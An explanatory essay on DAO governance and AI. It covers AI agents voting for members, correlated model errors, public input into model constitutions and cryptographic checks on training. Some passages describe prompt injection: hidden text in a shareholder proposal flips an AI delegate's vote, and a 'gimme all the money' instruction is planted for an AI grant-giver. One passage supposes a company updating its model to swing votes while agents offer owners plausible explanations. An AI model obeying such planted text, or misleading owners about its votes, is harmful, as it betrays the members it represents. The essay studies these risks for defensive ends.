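None of these studies gave the same decisions to a DAO and to a company board, an expert panel or a citizens' assembly, so we can't tell from them which decides better. Balietti and colleagues come closest by comparing DAO votes with shareholder votes, where proposals from management rarely fail and managers win close votes more often than chance would predict. People who write DAO proposals seem to have much of the same advantage, even though DAOs were supposed to remove it by removing the managers. The comparison doesn't measure whether the winning proposals were wise. It also leaves out most board decisions, which boards make without asking shareholders.

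*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) makes a theoretical case for DAOs, arguing that centralised bodies decide worse because few people contribute information and those few tend to think alike. It accepts that quick decisions from the top often work better in a crisis. Its criticism of centralised bodies could also apply to a DAO where two delegates hold most of the votes.

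By Condorcet's arithmetic, three independent experts who are each right 90 per cent of the time do about as well in a majority vote as 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Which group decides better depends on how much more the experts know, and on whether they reached their views separately or learned them from the same teachers.

A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group that studies a question before deciding. Strnad points out that members of a small group have more reason to study, since each vote is more likely to affect the outcome, and that drawing a new group each time makes bribery harder. But the group loses the knowledge of the people left out, and busy experts may refuse to serve. If a DAO replaced 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time with 11 of them chosen at random, its accuracy would drop from 98 per cent to 75 per cent.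 To make up the difference, studying the question would have to raise each member's accuracy from 60 per cent to about 78 per cent.

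## AI systems as voters and delegates

Most DAO members don't have time to study proposals, so they either miss the vote or let a delegate vote for them. Each member could instead have an AI agent that reads every proposal and votes as the member would. Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* describes a hypothetical phone that continually votes for its owner based on their views, but also warns about losing privacy and leaving decisions to AI systems without human deliberation.

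DAOs have a particular reason to try letting AI agents vote on members' behalf, since low turnout makes it cheap to steal a treasury by winning a vote. If the thousands of BonkDAO members who didn't vote had used such agents, some might have found the clause that sent the money to the attacker and voted no.

### Buterin's plan

In January 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin named two obstacles to better DAOs, a lack of privacy and the fatigue of having to make decisions every week (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). On 21 February he published a plan to address both. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We use personal LLMs to solve the attention problem," meaning large language models that each work for one person.

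The agent learns its owner's views from their past messages and stated values, then votes on routine matters by itself. If a decision is important, or the agent can't tell what its owner would want, it explains the background and asks. Buterin thinks this gives people more control than ordinary delegation, where they lose their influence once they assign their votes.

Agents would also help before the vote. Some would summarise the public debate and point out where people agree, so that members could learn from one another before answering. Others would bet on whether members will accept a proposal, and people who submit spam would lose money. Because the bets are on acceptance, they could also filter out good but unpopular ideas.

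The ballot would be secret. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the voter is eligible without revealing their wallet address or choice, which is meant to prevent bribery and coercion. Secret voting makes an ordinary delegate less accountable, but a personal agent has only one owner, who can check what it did. The owner could still sell the vote by letting a buyer write the agent's instructions, and the proof of eligibility would remain valid.

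For confidential matters such as job applications, the agent would work inside a trusted execution environment or use multi-party computation, which lets several computers work out a result without any of them seeing all the data. The agent would release only its judgement. Because the file would stay private, the agent's owner couldn't check whether the agent had judged it well.

Buterin calls the idea of one AI system governing everyone dystopian because it produces "slop when AI is weak" and is "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong", according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. A weak system would make poor decisions for everybody, and a strong one with the powers of a government could do enormous harm if its goals were wrong. In September 2025, he had given a more practical reason, which was that if an AI system hands out grants, people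 will hide instructions such as "gimme all the money" wherever it might read them (ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*).

*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes something close to what he rejects. Its DAO introduces AI in stages. In the last stage, software identifies the groups a proposal would affect, creates an AI agent to represent each, and combines the agents' scores into a final decision without human review. The DAO publishes the reasoning, but no member instructs the agents or can overrule them.

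### Agreement with past votes

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Lido. For each proposal, the software gathered the text, the forum discussion, the votes so far, market data and the results of similar proposals. It then prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to choose the option best for the DAO's long-term growth. The model didn't represent any particular member, so the study offers little evidence of how well a personal agent would follow its owner's views.

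The AI voter chose the winning option 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 76.6 per cent for people who had voted on at least five proposals. Capponi and colleagues conclude that an AI voter could be a viable substitute for the average human voter.

But most of these results were easy to predict. The winning option received 94 per cent of the voting power on average. DAO members approve most proposals that reach a vote, so a program that always votes yes would match most results without reading anything. On the 156 proposals where the winner got 60 per cent or less, the AI voter matched the result only 54.2 per cent of the time. Its lead over human voters also depends on the measure. When the researchers weighted agreement by tokens, the AI voter scored 91.2 per cent and human voters 90.8.

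Even perfect agreement with past decisions wouldn't show good judgement, because the test counts all of them as correct. A voter would score higher by supporting a harmful proposal that passed, even a theft like BonkDAO's, than by opposing it.

Capponi and colleagues also looked at token price changes within three days. The price rose after 46 to 52 per cent of the AI voter's choices in most groups of proposals, but after only 32 per cent in the smallest group. The DAOs' real decisions had a similar record. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI voter's choices made economic sense, but the two records could hardly differ much, because the AI voter and the DAOs chose the same option more than nine times in ten. A coin flip would also have done about as well as either.

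In the close votes, an average of 66.8 per cent of voters agreed with the AI voter, but those voters held only 45.3 per cent of the voting power. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, AI voters might side with ordinary members against large holders.

### Changing a vote by changing the text

A personal agent has to read proposals written by people who want its vote. Political scientist Andrew Hall tested how easily they could mislead such an agent in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He was responding to reports that the bank JPMorgan would use AI to vote the shares in $7 trillion of client assets, instead of relying on proxy advisers, the firms that tell investors how to vote.

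Hall built his own delegate with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, and described his political views to it. He then showed it a proposal from Microsoft shareholders who wanted the company to publish a report on whether its AI products threatened human rights. The delegate recommended voting no, for the same reasons Hall would have given. Next he added text that the model could read but people couldn't see. The text falsely described the proposal as a simple request for transparency backed by large investors and both leading proxy advisers, and the delegate changed its recommendation to yes.

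Hall built a second agent, using the older Claude Sonnet 4, to imitate the proxy adviser ISS. It matched ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real shareholder proposals. Most of his attempts to mislead it with new wording failed. But the agent changed its vote from no to yes on a proposal about diversity at Disney after he added a section calling the subject a priority for institutional investors.

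Various rewordings also swayed a version of the agent without the ISS instructions, but Hall doesn't say how often his attacks failed. He notes that current models often recognise hidden instructions, and that newer ones may be harder to fool. But unlike a political campaign, which can only test slogans on a focus group, someone writing a proposal can privately test hundreds of drafts on the same models that will vote, and needs only one that works.

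Hall recommends instructing agents to judge a proposal by what it would do and to ignore claims about who supports it. He also wants software that warns users when a small change in wording changes an agent's recommendation. DAOs have another defence because an on-chain proposal includes the code that will run if it passes. An agent could check what that code does before reading the proposer's description.

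The owner's instructions also affect how an AI votes. The ISS imitator's agreement rate changed noticeably depending on whether Hall emphasised shareholder value or accountability to a wider group. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a model profiles of voters and asked it to vote for them, either as a "delegate" following the person's wishes or as a "trustee" serving their long-term interests. The same person's vote could change with the instruction. Most people will probably keep the default instructions, so the company that wrote them could influence many votes at once.

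### Voting for people who abstain

Agents could also vote only on behalf of people who would otherwise not vote. *Generative AI voting* (2026) emulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and compared the AI systems' choices with human ones. The AI choices were more consistent in simple majority elections than on ballots that asked for detailed preferences. Such agents therefore suit most DAO votes, which offer only yes, no or abstain, but not quadratic ballots, where the agent also has to estimate how much its owner cares.

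The study found that AI representatives could make up for abstentions and restore fair, representative results, especially under a rule called equal shares. This rule gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. If 100 voters divide $10,000, each controls $100, and 20 people can fund a $2,000 project even if the other 80 prefer something else. An AI representative that misjudges what its voter wants misspends $100. In a close majority vote, the same mistake could decide where all the money goes.

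Nobody knows how people who abstained would have voted, so evidence of this kind is indirect. People may also abstain deliberately, because they trust the other voters or don't want to help a proposal reach its quorum. If agents vote automatically on everything, every proposal will meet its quorum, and meeting it will no longer show that enough people took an interest.

Small errors can change the result of a vote if they all favour the same side. Suppose 55 per cent of members oppose a proposal, and their agents misread one opponent in ten as a supporter but never make the opposite mistake. Recorded opposition falls to 49.5 per cent, and the proposal passes.

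### Why a thousand agents may count as two

Condorcet's jury theorem predicts accurate decisions from large groups only if the voters judge independently. AI agents built on the same model may not judge independently, because they learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* agents each estimate how much harm a proposal will do, and the errors in their estimates have a variance (a measure of spread) of *σ*². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of *σ*²/*n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. A smaller group of independent agents would do equally well if its size were

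*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/500.5, or about two. A million agents would also count as about two, because the result cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

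The formula is exact for averages of estimates but only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by having copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Ten copies trading together were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone. Using 40 copies made no clear difference.

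Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, so developers have good reason to keep using it. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlation.

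Models from different companies can share mistakes too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula the three models counted as about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three were less accurate than the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. These are older models, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models and, according to Begin and colleagues, found that correlated errors become more common as models become more capable.

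*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such figures depend on what researchers compare them with. If two models get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, they will agree more often than chance would predict, even if neither has influenced the other. Likewise, an event that surprises everyone will produce large errors in every forecast. This is a good reason not to blame all the correlation on AI training, but when a community has to vote on a hard question, its agents will still be wrong together.

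People aren't independent either. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, at which 1,000 people count as only three to ten independent forecasters. That is still better than the one or two for AI agents, but the difference is much smaller than it would be if people's errors were independent.

The formula applies to mistakes, not to shared wishes. If 1,000 members all want lower fees and their agents vote that way, each vote should count. The danger is greatest when the agents have to judge facts, such as whether an AI model is safe to release.

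### When the company under judgement supplies the voters' agents

Suppose a community votes on whether an AI company may release a new model, and many members' agents run on that company's current model. The company could benefit without cheating. If its training data led its models to underestimate some danger, the agents could miss the same danger that the company's own tests had missed, and their approval would look like independent confirmation.

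A dishonest company could go further and change the result of a vote by updating its model. If the model handles 30 per cent of the ballots and the update moves a fifth of those from no to yes, a proposal that would have lost by 47 to 53 wins by 53 to 47. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, especially in a secret ballot, because each agent could give its owner a reasonable explanation for its vote. Neither DAO-AI nor Hall's experiment tested whether models favour the companies that made them, so the likelihood of this is unknown.

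The problem is worse when a few companies supply most of the AI systems. Hall imagines three systems controlling 80 per cent of shareholder votes, so that companies and activists study what influences the three models' votes instead of trying to persuade millions of investors. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* argues that AI in democratic institutions should spread power, and warns that courts could come to depend on one dominant product from a large technology company. A DAO whose members all used the same agent would have a similar weakness, even if its tokens were evenly distributed.

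### Possible safeguards

Members could use different models. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, the errors of models from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten agents counted as 2.2 independent agents instead of 1.4. Telling copies of one model to reason in different ways, for instance as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Personal agents might get some of this benefit automatically because their owners' views differ. But at a correlation of 0.40, even an unlimited number of agents counts as only 2.5 independent agents.

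Local models, which run on the owner's computer, would better protect a vote from interference by the company that made them. The company can't see the owner's messages, change the model just before a vote, or switch it off. Local models would protect a vote less well from honest mistakes that the company's models share, because biases from training remain. Attackers can also download the same model to test their proposals on it.

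Human confirmation can catch errors that the agents share. A member who faces 1,000 decisions a year could realistically review the 20 most important. But if a manipulated proposal misleads an agent, the agent may not ask its owner to confirm the vote, because the answer looks clear. A fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring the owner's approval for any vote on spending more than 1 per cent of the treasury or on releasing an AI model. This would slow those votes, because agents could vote within minutes but their owners would need days to read and answer.

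Having people confirm an AI agent's votes helps only if they think for themselves. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open on Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign that language models' errors had spread to human forecasts. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, and people who hand their votes to an agent because they are short of time are probably more likely than those forecasters to accept its recommendations.

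A DAO could also cap the share of voting power that AI agents may use. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss such a cap in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents and blockchains, but find no DAO that enforces one. A cap would at least limit the damage if the agents all made the same mistake. If it were 20 per cent and the DAO's quorum were higher, the agents couldn't pass a proposal without some votes from people.

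It is hard to know which votes to count towards the cap, because an agent's signature looks the same as its owner's. Proof of personhood can show that a human registered the account, but not that the human chose how to vote. A DAO could require agents to run on hardware that signs a statement of which model they used, but members could avoid the cap by asking a chatbot how to vote and casting the vote themselves.

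## Community votes over an AI model, and how they could be enforced

DAOs mostly vote on their own money and software. A community could vote on how a company trains an AI model, but the model would be on the company's servers, where no smart contract can change it. Researchers have run several experiments on this kind of voting but have done far less work on making the results binding.

### Which choices suit a community

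Allen and colleagues sort the decisions involved in training a model by how well a community could make them. Communities are best suited to decisions about values and acceptable behaviour, because these depend on what people want. Engineers can't settle by measurement, for example, whether a chatbot should help a novelist write a convincing poisoner. Decisions about the model's internal structure, such as its number of layers, are the least suitable, because most members would be guessing and a majority vote wouldn't make their guesses more reliable.

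Members could sensibly discuss only some of a model's training data. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and nobody could collect useful opinions on all of it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it behaves, and members could discuss these examples.

Deciding when a model is safe enough to release requires a value judgement and a measurement. Members could decide that a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to at most one medical question in 10,000, but checking that limit is a job for specialists. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the limit, they would need about 30,000 test answers with no dangerous ones, and the questions would have to resemble those patients ask. A community that voted on the test as well as the limit could easily choose a test with far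 too few questions.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The best-documented experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and the developer trains the chatbot towards the chosen answers. The principles are in plain English, so members of the public can write them too.

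For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because an earlier trial without this screening had produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

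The researchers cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, but also proposals that the training method couldn't carry out, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

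A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other scores only 0.285, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which overlapped by about half. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, but rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly better on harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's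 model explained why scientists accept it as real, while the other model declined to answer.

Because only the constitution differed, this is good evidence that public principles can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow any specific principle. The experiment also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

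*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this objection because it gives each of the two groups something close to a veto, but it doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both. If 5 per cent of each group object to a principle because it would harm them, the principle still scores 0.90.

### Ten teams and a vote on a blockchain

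OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Almost 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the winning teams found that people's opinions changed often, even from day to day. A single vote may therefore record views that don't last. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which would bias any vote held only on the internet.

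One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that political opponents could agree on. All its guidelines from American participants, including those on vaccine information, had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Every session also included a few people who objected to any limit on which questions an AI assistant may answer, and a majority vote overrides their objection.

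Another team, Inclusive.AI, used a DAO's tools. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested them with 114 American internet users. Participants talked with a chatbot and then with one another about how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had interpreted a six-minute clip of a 2020 presidential debate. They had 48 hours to vote on how future models should handle such videos, and voted through Snapshot using tokens on the Optimism network.

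The researchers compared quadratic voting with weighted voting, in which people divide their tokens among the options and each token counts as one vote. They also compared equal shares of tokens with a split that gave 20 per cent of participants 80 per cent of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. With 100 people and 100 tokens, 20 early adopters would have four tokens each and the other 80 people a quarter of a token each. Weighted voting would give the early adopters 80 per cent of the votes. Under quadratic voting, four tokens give two votes and a quarter of a token gives half a vote, so each group would have 40 votes if each person put all their tokens on one option.

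Quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of political equality, and they thought that with equal tokens it was less likely to produce an unexpected result. These findings reflect how fair the process felt to an average of fewer than 30 people per version, and they can't show which voting rule leads to better decisions. Some participants doubted that anyone would apply the result to a real model, and suggested government guidelines to ensure that this happened. Allen and colleagues similarly criticize Inclusive.AI and similar projects for using the blockchain to hold votes but hardly exploring whether it could help enforce them.

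These were all early experiments, and none of them bound a developer to do anything.

### What developers do with public input

OpenAI has since consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the model applying it had already learned from human preferences.

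OpenAI staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, they adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without showing participants the final proposals. OpenAI justified keeping control by arguing that people judging one answer at a time can't see wider dangers, such as a permissive rule that would let someone manipulate voters on a huge scale. This is a fair criticism of the survey, but a weaker argument against a citizens' assembly, whose members would have time to hear about such dangers.

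Public input was still advisory in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback is one of several things that prompt changes to the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. In October the company reorganised the Model Spec around five core values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

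Anthropic doesn't put its constitution to a vote either. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, list "several Claude models" among the authors and thank external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the document ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses' instructions above users'. Lawfare asked whether outsiders who examine the document will ever have real authority to amend it. Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's lead authors, suggested in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that official democratic processes might one day scrutinise such documents, though he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

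Publishing a model's rules does help, because people can't vote on rules they have never seen. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world now publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but have little independent guidance on writing them.

Critics want much more than consultation. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make the important choices without political accountability, and cites polling in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development to put safeguards in place. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Allen and colleagues doubt that companies will volunteer for such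 arrangements, because they have little commercial reason to give up control of their models.

### From the count to the company's servers

Suppose a DAO votes that a company must fine-tune its next chatbot on a constitution the members have approved. A smart contract can count the votes and store the result with a hash of the constitution, so nobody can later dispute what the members chose. Beyond that, it can only pay or punish the company with tokens it already holds, and for that it needs evidence of two things:

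- The company trained a model under the rule.
- That model, and no other, is answering users.

Without evidence that the model it serves is the one it trained to satisfy the DAO, a company could serve a cheaper or less restricted model instead. It could also serve the right model with the wrong instructions. Developers usually add a text called a system prompt before the user's message, and this can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model, so the evidence has to cover the system prompt too. Lawfare notes that Anthropic publishes such prompts while other labs keep theirs private.

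### A fingerprint of the weights

The company keeps the model's parameters, also called its weights, in a very large file, and can publish a hash of that file as a fingerprint. If the company later changes even one parameter, the file's hash will no longer match the published one.

Hashing a model's weights and recording the fingerprint on a blockchain takes little time or storage, whatever the model's size. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which a computer reading one gigabyte a second can hash in a little over half an hour. The fingerprint takes 32 bytes on the blockchain. The company doesn't have to release the weights, which matters because anyone who had them could strip out the model's safeguards.

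But a fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed. It doesn't show how the company trained the model or whether users are talking to that model. Outsiders without the file can't check the fingerprint themselves, so the community still has to trust whoever does. The other methods all start from a fingerprint and are meant to connect it to something the company did.

### Hardware that signs its work

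A trusted execution environment, which is isolated hardware, can connect a vote to the model with the least computation. The company loads the model into the hardware, which checks the model's fingerprint, produces the answer and signs both. A smart contract then only has to verify the signature. The same hardware could run the fine-tuning program and sign a statement identifying the starting model, the constitution and the resulting model.

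In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, this protection slowed typical queries to language models of up to 70 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent. No other method that checks the whole computation is as close to ready for everyday use on large models.

The community has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that Intel's secure hardware uses to sign its statements. With those keys they could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's chips, which relies on the processor beside them. The attack requires physical access, which the operator being checked has because it owns the building. Allen and colleagues consider the method suitable only where people already have some reason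 to trust the operator. Using a data centre that a third party runs, or that inspectors could visit, would give people part of that reason.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In another approach, the company puts down a deposit and posts its result, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set period. A challenger also puts down a deposit and posts a different result.

The contract can't repeat the whole computation, so it searches for a step where the two sides' results start to differ. Each side has kept a hash of the computer's memory after every step, and the contract compares their hashes from the halfway point. If the hashes match, the error must be in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the part with the error until one step is left, which takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. The two sides agree on the memory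 before that step and disagree about it afterwards, so the contract runs the step itself and takes the deposit of whichever side was wrong.

Arbitrum and Optimism already settle disputes over ordinary transactions in a similar way. Disputes over AI models are harder to settle, partly because of rounding. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it gets 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two 0.004s first, it gets 1.01. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest parties can reach slightly different results, and the contract would penalize one of them.

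The Verde system avoids this by fixing the order of every operation, so that different chips produce the same numbers. Another system, TAO, lets each operation's result differ by a small amount that its developers have calculated or measured beforehand. They reported that this added 0.3 per cent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, when nobody raised a dispute.

Another problem is that hashing the memory after every tiny step would slow an AI model far too much. Larger steps, such as multiplying two big tables of numbers, need fewer hashes, but they are too large for a smart contract to repeat. Verde therefore relies on referees with enough computing power to repeat them, and TAO can hand a disputed step to a committee.

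The method works if at least one honest challenger is watching and has everything needed to repeat the computation. If a company keeps its model secret, hardly anyone can do this. The company could give chosen auditors access to the weights, but the community would then depend on those auditors to notice a false result and object in time. To check training, the auditors would also need all the training data and roughly as much computing power as the company used.

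### Proofs that keep the model secret

Zero-knowledge proofs work without challengers or special chips. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model, runs the model, and produces a short proof that the answer came from that model and that question. The contract can check the proof with little computation, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. The community still has to trust the cryptography and the software that translates the model into equations a proof can cover.

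Producing the proofs is slow. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, but the run itself takes a tiny fraction of that time. Proofs take longer for long conversations. Later systems are faster for small models, but Allen and colleagues still describe the technology as early-stage and too slow for a busy chatbot.

Most of these systems also round the model's numbers more coarsely, because proofs work badly with ordinary decimals. The rounded model can therefore answer slightly differently from the one users normally get. If the company serves the ordinary version, its proof applies only to a close copy of the model people are using.

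The company would only have to prove a random sample of its answers. Suppose it secretly uses the wrong model for 1 per cent of answers, and the DAO demands proofs for 300 answers chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one answer from the wrong model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours. The company would have to publish hashes of all its answers before the draw, because otherwise it could rerun the selected questions on the right model.

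Another test needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the model's intermediate numbers. The company publishes hashes of its weights and of every intermediate number from a run. A checker picks one output at random and follows a path back through the layers to the question, confirming at each layer that the numbers fit the weights. This adds only milliseconds. The test is good at catching a company that has secretly swapped in another model, because a model that behaves differently also has different intermediate numbers. Researchers haven't yet made it secure against a company that invents all the numbers.

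### Proofs of training

The DAO voted on how the company should train its model, and methods that check answers can't establish by themselves whether the company complied. A proof of training would show that the company started with a model that has one fingerprint, ran an agreed program on data with a second fingerprint, and ended with the model whose fingerprint is on the blockchain.

Proving a model's training is much harder than proving an answer, because training repeats a larger computation many thousands of times. In 2024 a system called Kaizen proved the training of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each step used 16 images and took about 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, for a model with less than a thousandth of the parameters that zkLLM handled. Allen and colleagues conclude that verifiable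 training is far from ready for the most advanced models.

The company could more easily prove that it followed a rule about fine-tuning than one about pretraining, because fine-tuning takes far less computation. It could publish a fingerprint of the pretrained model and prove only what it did afterwards. Members could then confirm that the company had used their constitution, though they would learn nothing about the pretraining.

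Some researchers prove narrower claims. With ZkAudit, a company proves once that its hidden data produced its hidden model. Auditors can later ask, for example, whether a certain document was in the data, and get a proof with each answer. Confidential-PROFITT comes closest to what the DAO wants, since it proves that a developer trained a model under a fairness rule while keeping both the model and the data secret. It works on decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a series of simple tests and are much simpler than a chatbot.

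In a different approach, several parties do the same training, and only those whose results are close together get paid. Researchers have tried this on small models. But two models can have nearly identical parameters and still behave differently, so a cheat could search for a harmful model close enough to the honestly trained one to get paid.

### How large a deposit would have to be

Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put down a deposit and lose it if they fail to submit proof that they trained a model as the community decided. This would apply slashing, the penalty Ethereum uses for its validators, to an AI company. A missing proof would be enough to trigger the penalty, so the community wouldn't need to catch a company that stays silent. But for large models, the company would have to submit something weaker than a proof of training, such as a signed statement from its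 hardware, and that could be false.

Let *G* be what the company gains by breaking the rule, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *D* the deposit. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *D* > *G*

If the company stands to gain $500 million and has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the deposit must exceed $1 billion. If the company would also lose its gain when caught, for instance because customers leave, its expected gain falls to (1 − *p*) × *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *G* is the gain, so the deposit can be smaller.

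| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if the company keeps the $500 million | Deposit needed if it loses the $500 million when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $556 million | $56 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion | $49.5 billion |

The chance of detection is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends on the easiest way to cheat. A proof might expose almost any false claim about the company's declared model, but if the chance of discovering a second, undeclared model is only 10 per cent, the DAO would still need the $5 billion deposit.

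Large deposits are expensive for honest companies too. If money earns 5 per cent a year elsewhere, locking up $1 billion costs $50 million annually. A 1 per cent annual risk of losing it through a software fault or a mistaken ruling adds an expected loss of $10 million a year. If the deposit is held in a token and the token's price halves, the deterrent halves too.

Ethereum can slash a validator automatically because two contradictory signatures are proof of the offence. An employee's report that the company has trained a secret model isn't proof of that kind, so somebody has to judge whether it is true. If the DAO's members are the judges and the confiscated money goes to their treasury, they have a large financial incentive to convict. The contract could destroy the money instead, but the members would still have to decide whether the employee was telling the truth.

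### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if cryptographers solved the speed problems and the company could prove that it fine-tuned its chatbot on the members' constitution, the chatbot could still be unsafe. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. A proof of training would be just as valid for that model as for a safe one. The members would need separate tests of the chatbot's behavior, and even a proof that the company reported the results honestly couldn't cover dangers the testers hadn't thought of.

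The proof also would not show that the company had trained no other model, because it covers only one computation and the company may have thousands of other machines. The company could prove that it followed the rule for its public chatbot and still train a second model without the rule, for its own use or for a customer. Ruling that out would require knowing how many suitable chips the company has and what each of them was doing, which requires inspectors or records from outside the blockchain.

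The company also has to agree to take part. A company that could gain $500 million by breaking the rule has the same reason not to put down a deposit, and it risks nothing by staying out. The companies most willing to join would be those that meant to follow the rule anyway. A DAO could try to make joining worthwhile, for example by organising customers who buy only from members, but their business would have to be worth more to the company than its freedom to ignore the vote.

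A community that can't persuade a company could instead take a model whose weights are public and fine-tune it on its own constitution. Different communities could keep different versions, so each would get the chatbot it voted for, but the company's model would not change.

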